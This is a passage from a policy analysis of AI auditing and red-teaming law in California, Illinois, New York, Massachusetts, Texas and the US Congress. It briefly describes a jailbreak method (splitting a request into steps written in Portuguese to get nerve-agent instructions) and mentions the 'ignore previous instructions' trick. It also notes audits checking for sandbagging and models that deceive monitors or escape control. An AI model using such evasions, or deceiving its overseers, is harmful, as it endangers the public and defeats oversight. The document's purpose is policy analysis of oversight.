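The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. The report more tentatively recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to testers. State assignment would probably do more for independence than any of the rules in AB 1405. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. State assignment would ease that pressure, but officials would need to know enough to match auditors to the right models, and they could also favor some auditors unfairly.

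The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would be a poor idea while audits are voluntary, because it would charge companies more for choosing to be audited. If every large developer had to undergo testing, none could skip it to avoid the surcharge.

The shutdown power would apply if a developer could not or would not contain a dangerous system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

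This power would let California act on an outside tester's finding, which none of its current auditing laws provides for. But the threshold is very high, as it should be for an order to switch off a product that millions of people may use. Finding four ways around a chatbot's chemistry safeguards would seldom prove that a catastrophe was imminent. To act on findings like that, the state would need ordinary powers to demand a repair or delay a release, enforced through the proposed baseline standards.

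Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. All of them concern catastrophic risk. The report does not cover discrimination or harm to children's mental health, though its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms.

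None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention mandatory testing. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse the particular proposals.

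### Doing the minimum or putting on a show

In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. Some specialists in AI auditing are less sure. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do as little as they can when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes.

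New York City set a precedent in 2021 by passing a law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that a company that tests voluntarily may do so only to reassure people, without really wanting to find anything wrong. She believes strong legal requirements can prevent that.

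Both describe real behavior, but the case for a mandate seems stronger for frontier models. If companies do only the minimum, lawmakers can raise it, for example by requiring 20 days of testing on a version without safeguards. They have no such remedy when a company designs a voluntary test to make itself look good. O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation is harder to answer, because an auditor can more easily compel a company to hand over documents than get an engineer to volunteer doubts. Whistleblower protections help a little with that.

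California's present laws could lead to both problems. A company does not have to commission an audit, but if it does, it may gain an advantage in court whatever the auditor finds. It therefore has a reason to buy the cheapest audit that qualifies and advertise it as proof of responsibility. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Under AB 1405, however, the report goes to the company that paid for it, so a careless audit could easily go unnoticed by anyone qualified to criticize it.

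## The annual audit required by Illinois

Illinois goes further than California by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The audit requirement is the first in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The audit was still contested in committee, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

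### What the auditor must check

The audit applies to a "large frontier developer," a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the computing total. A start-up with an equally large model and little revenue has some reporting duties but does not need an auditor.

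The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. As under California's SB 53, the company chooses its own approach but must then follow it.

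The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the Act. The company's framework must cover the ten subjects, and the company must have followed it. The company must also have published the required report with each new model, sent the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoided false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so the audit does not cover harms such as a chatbot giving diet plans to 13-year-olds.

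The signed report must state whether the company "substantially complied." It must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend better ways to ensure compliance, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the executives in charge have real authority.

### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. A ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with ordinary auditing, since auditors are ordinarily expected to document their evidence. The Act also doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the models. An auditor could argue that trying out a safety filter was necessary, but the company could argue that the filter's logs were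 enough.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. This is a clear improvement on California's AB 1405, under which only the company receives the report. However, Illinois officials who ask to see more get access to the report "with redactions," whereas the EU's AI Office normally gets its reports in full.

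A company that skips the audit, violates the framework or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit isn't a violation in itself, but it could give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU's AI Act. The Illinois law doesn't let officials delay a release or order a repair because of a bad audit.

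### Passing the audit with a dangerous chatbot

The company whose chatbot must not help anyone make a chemical weapon could easily pass this audit. Its framework might promise that staff will test every new model with 500 chemistry requests, all in English, and that the company will release the model only if it refuses at least 95 percent of them. The auditor finds in the logs that staff ran the test in March and that the chatbot refused 485 requests, or 97 percent. The authorized executive approved the release two days later, and the company published its report on the day of the launch. The auditor therefore confirms that the company complied.

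In the same month, a red team splits its request into small steps, writes them in Portuguese and gets usable instructions for a nerve agent in an afternoon. The auditor made no mistake, because the framework contained no commitment about Portuguese. The Act calls for recommendations on how to ensure compliance, but not for a judgment on whether 95 percent is a sensible threshold or whether testing in one language is enough. A conscientious auditor might raise both points anyway, but the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

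The red team's finding could still matter to the next audit. If the company heard about the attack but kept telling the public that its chatbot never helps with chemical weapons in any language, that claim might be a materially false statement, which the Act forbids.

A hypothetical competitor promises much more, with 20 business days of outside testing and a safety committee's approval before each release. As a launch date approaches, it gives the testers four days, and the committee signs a week after the release. A red team then attacks the chatbot for two weeks and finds nothing serious. The auditor must still report two material deviations, and the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though this chatbot appears to be the safer of the two.

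The deviations matter because the company was lucky, and its next model may have a flaw that only a longer test would find. But its lawyers will probably conclude that it should have promised only four days of testing. California's SB 53 creates the same temptation to promise less, and a yearly audit makes it stronger because somebody will now check whether companies kept their promises.

### What a fuller audit would contain

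*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal from AVERI, would have auditors check a company against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own policies. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, so they could criticize the English-only test even if the company had carried it out perfectly. The proposal also covers harms that Illinois leaves out, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

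Its most useful idea is the "abstraction error," in which an audit is right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so that the conclusion no longer describes what customers use.
- A model that is safe in a chat window becomes dangerous when other software lets it carry out long chains of actions.
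- The public product is secure, but thieves can reach the model's weights through a poorly protected training system and then run the model without its safeguards.

The remedy is to examine the whole company, including its decision-making and its computing hardware, since unexplained computing time may point to an undisclosed training run. Illinois does fairly well here because its law applies to all of a company's frontier models and to internal use. It does worse on the second kind of error, because an annual audit can be out of date within days. The paper proposes that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

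The paper's four levels of assurance differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Testing has a place in all of them.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Testing | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
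| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Reruns of some company tests; extensive red teaming; checks for models that underperform on purpose | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Constant automated monitoring; study of the models' internals | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
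| 4. Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Hardware checks; red teams that attack the verification system | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper stresses that its cost figures are very uncertain. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it considered the top two levels not yet feasible. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits at the lowest level. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became common.

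An Illinois audit doesn't fit any of these levels, because the auditor could study the company's decisions as closely as at the second level without querying a model. The penalties also look small beside the paper's estimates of audit prices, since the largest fine for skipping a first audit is about the price of a moderate one. Few companies would want the bad publicity, but the fine alone would not deter them from skipping the audit.

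AVERI supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If Purser is right, an audit based mainly on documents will become less informative, since a company's records are limited by its own understanding of its models.

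### Who could do the work?

The Act's qualification rules for auditors are brief. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards," a phrase from financial accounting, and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

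James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company and so have an interest in the answer, asked in The Korea Times who meets this description. Large accounting firms can hire the AI experts they lack, but they have no established method for turning an expert's view of a model into an opinion they can sign. Specialist testers understand the models, but they sell tests, not opinions on legal compliance.

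The Malackowskis add that many testers have research relationships with AI companies, and say the law forbids this. Their reading goes further than the text, which forbids a "financial interest" without defining it, so an unpaid research partnership may well be allowed. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools, which seems a more serious conflict, might also be allowed. The Act also has no equivalent of California's rules against auditors reviewing their own earlier work.

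The obvious solution is a partnership in which an accounting firm leads the audit, signs the report, and hires a group such as SecureBio to test the biological safeguards. The Act's reference to "contracting with" experts seems to allow this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it where one organization lacks the necessary range of expertise. But the person who signs may not understand what the testers found, or may leave it out because the framework contains no commitment on the subject. Illinois does not, but should, require the lead auditor to publish the testers' conclusions in the testers' own words, subject to the usual redactions.

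Nobody licenses these auditors or can bar them from practicing. The Malackowskis compare this to the situation in 1894, when electrical fires had shown that manufacturers' assurances were not enough and an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An established profession doesn't guarantee sound audits either. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. California's registry of auditors, due to open a month before the Illinois duty begins, could do part of this.

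### New York City's experience

Illinois can learn from New York City's law on AI hiring tools, Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain tools for hiring or promotion must commission bias audits and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers checked, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

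Fewer than 5 percent had published an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool, and if they decide it doesn't, they have no audit to post. An outsider cannot tell from an employer's website whether it is exempt or ignoring the law, which is what the study's title refers to.

The city's own enforcers did not do much better. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the agency that enforces Local Law 144. The agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same number, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DiNapoli called the enforcement "ineffective," as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports,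 and criticized how the agency handled complaints. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Illinois will probably avoid the first of these failures, because it will be obvious if a company posts no audit. Only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under its law, and from January 2027 they must register with the state, which will publish their names.

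New York City's trouble with enforcement is more worrying, because evaluating a frontier developer's audit is harder than checking whether an employer has posted one. The Illinois agency mainly handles emergencies, yet it will have to spot weak audits from redacted documents. Developers must pay for the Act's administration, so the state can at least afford to hire experts. New York's audits were also narrow, measuring only whether a tool's results differed by race and gender. A tool that rejected every disabled applicant could have passed.

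### New York, Virginia and Massachusetts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois borrowed heavily from it, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains, but the RAISE Act does not require audits. Virginia has started by addressing the shortage of qualified auditors. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license them, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

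Massachusetts may go further than any of them. In July 2026 its Senate approved an amendment, published as *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that copies the Illinois audit requirement almost word for word and adds a separate evaluation of the models themselves. At least every 120 days, independent evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, with access to the company's most capable models and the right to ask questions. They would also state whether they disagreed with the company's risk report. The evaluators would publish the results themselves within 30 days, with limited redactions.

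This would address the flaw in the chemical-weapons example, because a second outsider would check whether the chatbot was dangerous, in addition to the one checking whether the company kept its promises. The independence rules are also stricter than those in Illinois. Evaluators would have to certify their funding and other work for the company to the attorney general, who would explore licensing and pooled funding. But the amendment doesn't oblige a company to fix what the evaluators find. Testing every large developer three times a year would also strain a field of a few dozen organizations, and the public might learn more from two thorough rounds than from three hurried ones.

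Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provision. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to consider an annual audit like the one in Illinois, warning against "fragmented oversight," according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The provision may never become law. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version contains no rules on frontier AI. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 and were still discussing it on December 3. The bill expires unless both chambers pass an agreed text by January 5, 2027. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubts that lawmakers will finish every bill now in negotiation, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026).

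Congress could also overrule the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing audit duties on developers, but under a summary that one of its sponsors issued in November, more protective state laws would stand.

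## The FRONTIER Act and rival proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace state audit laws like Illinois's with a federal system in which private firms licensed by the Commerce Department judge the largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Rival proposals would give the job to the National Security Agency or to evaluators who only have to register. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

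### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. Their duties grow with their size, which is measured over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Outside examination |
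|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None required, but each new model's report must state how far outsiders helped assess it |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) that reports at least every six months |

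The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois: an unlicensed auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own safety framework. The auditor has better access than in Illinois, covering staff and systems as well as documents. But under both audits, a company that promised to test its chatbot only in English would pass if it did so.

The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are adequate. It could hardly ignore that nobody had tested the chatbot in Portuguese. Its work also covers models that a company uses only internally.

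### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

The IVO must decide whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is about the same as California's, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A risk counts only if the model contributes to the harm by helping with a weapon, by attacking computers or committing serious crimes without human oversight, or by escaping control.

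Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring benefits worth $40 billion and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will help someone cause a $1 trillion epidemic. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well, and on a forecast of benefits that testers of biological or hacking risks are not trained to make. A more dangerous model can also pass if its expected benefits are large enough.

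Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid, since banning all catastrophic risk would probably rule out every frontier model. But two honest IVOs could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, which gives a developer a reason to look for the more optimistic IVO.

### Who decides whether to use a red team?

The bill mentions red teaming only once, in the section on state law. It lets the IVO choose its methods, within limits set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. To get a license, an applicant must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and who will do the work, and the under secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The under secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments.

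Regulation could therefore make red teaming compulsory. If it remains optional, one IVO could hire chemists to attack a model while another reads the company's test results and runs a fixed set of questions.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations, praised the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. Public red teaming supports this view, since the famous trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked at DEF CON in 2023. If a law prescribed particular attacks, testers would soon be checking for the wrong ones. But the bill would be stronger if it required skilled people to attack each model and let them choose their methods.

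Specialist red teams would not need their own licenses, because an IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to them if they met the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain responsible for the result. A group like SecureBio could test the biological safeguards as a subcontractor. If a developer gave the group only four days, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on access in its report.

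### Competition and the lenient verifier

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes." The bill tries to create that accountability by threatening IVOs with the loss of their licenses. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence from the industry, or models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. In the last case, the IVO can keep its license by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the company failed to act. An IVO that overlooked the Portuguese attack could therefore lose its whole business.

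This is a better incentive than anything in the California or Illinois laws. But the developer still chooses and pays its IVO, and the bill doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one. The bill forbids tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. Since few companies will reach the top tier, losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income. A lenient IVO might collect fees for years before a model it had verified failed badly enough to attract attention.

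The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless there is clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Victims of a catastrophe could therefore do little about an IVO that was only careless.

Strict licensing could also leave too few IVOs. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuseonx, warns that a shortage of approved assessors can work like a ban on new products. The bill's only direct response is to have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report to Congress on the market each year. The newsletter also cites a September *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing the bill's regulatory provisions.

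### From a bad report to an emergency order

An IVO must send its report to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. It has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough. Commerce receives a summary of the findings and the opinion.

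A company that skips these steps faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow the recommendations. The company could reply on time that it planned to change very little, and even if the IVO called this inadequate, the company would not have broken the law. Commerce could then order a new assessment. Fathom, which otherwise strongly supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps early.

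The secretary of commerce's stronger power, to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, applies only to an "imminent catastrophic risk." An IVO that finds such a risk must notify the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. Defying an order can cost $10 million a day, and willful violators risk up to ten years in prison.

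The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending." This may make imminence easier to prove than it sounds, because a risk can be present long before anyone is hurt. A chatbot might qualify if it reliably gave usable nerve-agent instructions that were unavailable elsewhere. A political appointee would have considerable power, because courts could not normally review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, although a company could bring constitutional claims.

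But the bill would also limit the rest of the government by making its procedure the only legal way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is a current concern because the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

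### The effect on state laws

States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. A state could no longer make a developer disclose the methods or results of red teaming for catastrophic risks, or give outsiders access to a model for such tests. States could still protect children, so a rule about chatbots giving diet plans to 13-year-olds would probably still be allowed.

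*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. The section on state law has no delayed starting date, but developers would have at least a year before their frameworks and first audits were due, and the first IVO assessments would come later still. Companies could therefore be free of the state duties for some time before the federal ones applied.

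The technology industry argues that companies need one set of rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said at a December 1 debate that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. That is true of many AI laws but less so of this bill's audits, which small businesses would not have to undergo. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

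Trahan has moved toward Butler's position. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised bill that would leave more protective state laws in place. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the revision would also expand independent verification, let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. These changes address the bill's most serious weaknesses, but Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

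### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI, the federal testing center, would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years.

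That money is the best argument for the older version. The FRONTIER Act gives its new under secretary a long list of duties and no budget, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains in detail. The older version also protected whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new bill gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

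The main objection to the draft was that it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models. Both the block and the audit duty would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block a narrower set of state laws, but with no expiry date.

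According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft's sponsors split it up because it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government itself to examine the models. His American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would make the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA information about training and safety tests, and access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency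 would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible extension of 30 more.

Gottheimer argues that private testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about the clearances. Under his proposal, a company also could not replace the NSA with another tester, and it would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. None of the other proposals ties a model's release so directly to a tester's findings.

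The obvious objection to the bill is delay. Sixty days is a long time for companies that update their models every few months, and each substantial change would start another review. The bill limits the delay by allowing a release if the government misses its deadline, but officials could then help a favored company by letting the time run out. Officials hostile to a company could ask for the extension and make costly recommendations. Both are plausible after the administration's quarrels with Anthropic and the turnover at CAISI.

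A review before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal testing.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, after the company shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, outside evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.

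To stop a model under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the act calls catastrophic. According to CNA, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The list does not include chemical weapons, so a chatbot that gives nerve-agent instructions might stay on sale.

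Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a mixed review of Anthropic's draft bill by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. He found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on the government's authority to write detailed rules, but better on auditors' access to information. He also saw a respectable reason for weaker powers, since a president could abuse strong ones against a company they disliked, a risk Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about.

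Registration also has advantages, since it is quick and officials could not easily use it to exclude an evaluator who had embarrassed them. But a register only shows who the evaluators are. A careless evaluator could keep finding clients because it would have no license to lose and almost no federal rules on how to test. The draft would also override state rules on outside audits. The risk that developers will shop for a lenient evaluator is therefore greater than under the FRONTIER Act.

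Anthropic has defended the draft as an early text for discussion. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but was not satisfied because he thought the federal standard offered in exchange was still too weak.

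### Prospects in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. His co-author is still rewriting the bill, so it is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when every unfinished bill expires. Gottheimer's bill is also in committee, and no member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's proposal.

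Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, can veto what they pass. Democrats therefore have less reason to accept the compromises of July, but they are not certain to get more.

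One of the new House leaders, Ted Lieu of California, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, which would let states go further. He also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Because that attack started inside a structured test, a developer could argue that the bill would not cover it.

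## Laws that already give red teaming a legal effect

The bills in Congress would make AI companies answer to outside examiners, but a Texas law already lets companies use red teaming as a defense. Since January 1, 2026, courts there may not hold a company liable for a violation it discovered through red-team testing. Colorado passed a stricter version of this defense in 2024 and has since replaced the act that contained it. The European Union, by contrast, requires the most important banks to undergo supervised attacks.

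### The Texas defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. It has no revenue or computing threshold, so it covers a start-up's chatbot as well as a frontier model.

Its main prohibitions are narrow because they depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or develop it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, document the repair and change its internal policies. If the company does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and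 $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

The defense is in the chapter of the state's business code published as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing ("including adversarial testing or red-team testing"), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. For an internal review, the company must also substantially comply with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognized framework, but this condition does not apply to red teaming. The company can use its own staff for red teaming, and the clause does not require it to report or repair the violation. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, calls this protection "self-discovery" and lists it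 separately from the right to cure.

The feedback can come from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred." An uninvited group such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate could therefore give a company a defense by telling it what it had done wrong. On a literal reading, even the attorney general's notice might count as feedback, which would make the law almost impossible to enforce. A court would probably look for a narrower reading.

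The defense matters only for systems already in use, because the attorney general cannot seek penalties over undeployed ones. It is also poorly suited to prohibitions based on intent, since a company usually knows what it intended without red teaming. It makes most sense when one part of a company has done something that the rest did not know about.

### A biased hiring assistant

Suppose a company sells employers a hiring assistant built on a foundation model. A product manager has secretly instructed the assistant to favor applicants under 40. The company's own red team submits 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the assistant picks the younger applicant in 430 pairs. The team then finds the instruction.

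| Law | The company removes the instruction | The company files the report away and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, in force | It has a defense and, if the attorney general sends a notice, can also rely on its right to cure | The wording still appears to protect it |
| Colorado's 2024 act | It has a defense against the attorney general if it also follows recognized risk frameworks | It has no defense |
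| Colorado's replacement, from January 2027 | It has no special defense, and ordinary discrimination law applies | The same, and the report may prove that it knew |

In the second case, the Texas attorney general could reasonably reply that managers who have read the report and kept the instruction are choosing to discriminate, and that the company can hardly claim to have discovered that choice by testing. If a court agreed and treated the next 90 days as a continuing violation, the penalty would be between $180,000 and $3.6 million. If the court followed the statute's literal wording, the company would pay nothing. The legislature could remove the doubt by requiring companies to promptly fix the violations they find.

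### Colorado's stricter version and its repeal

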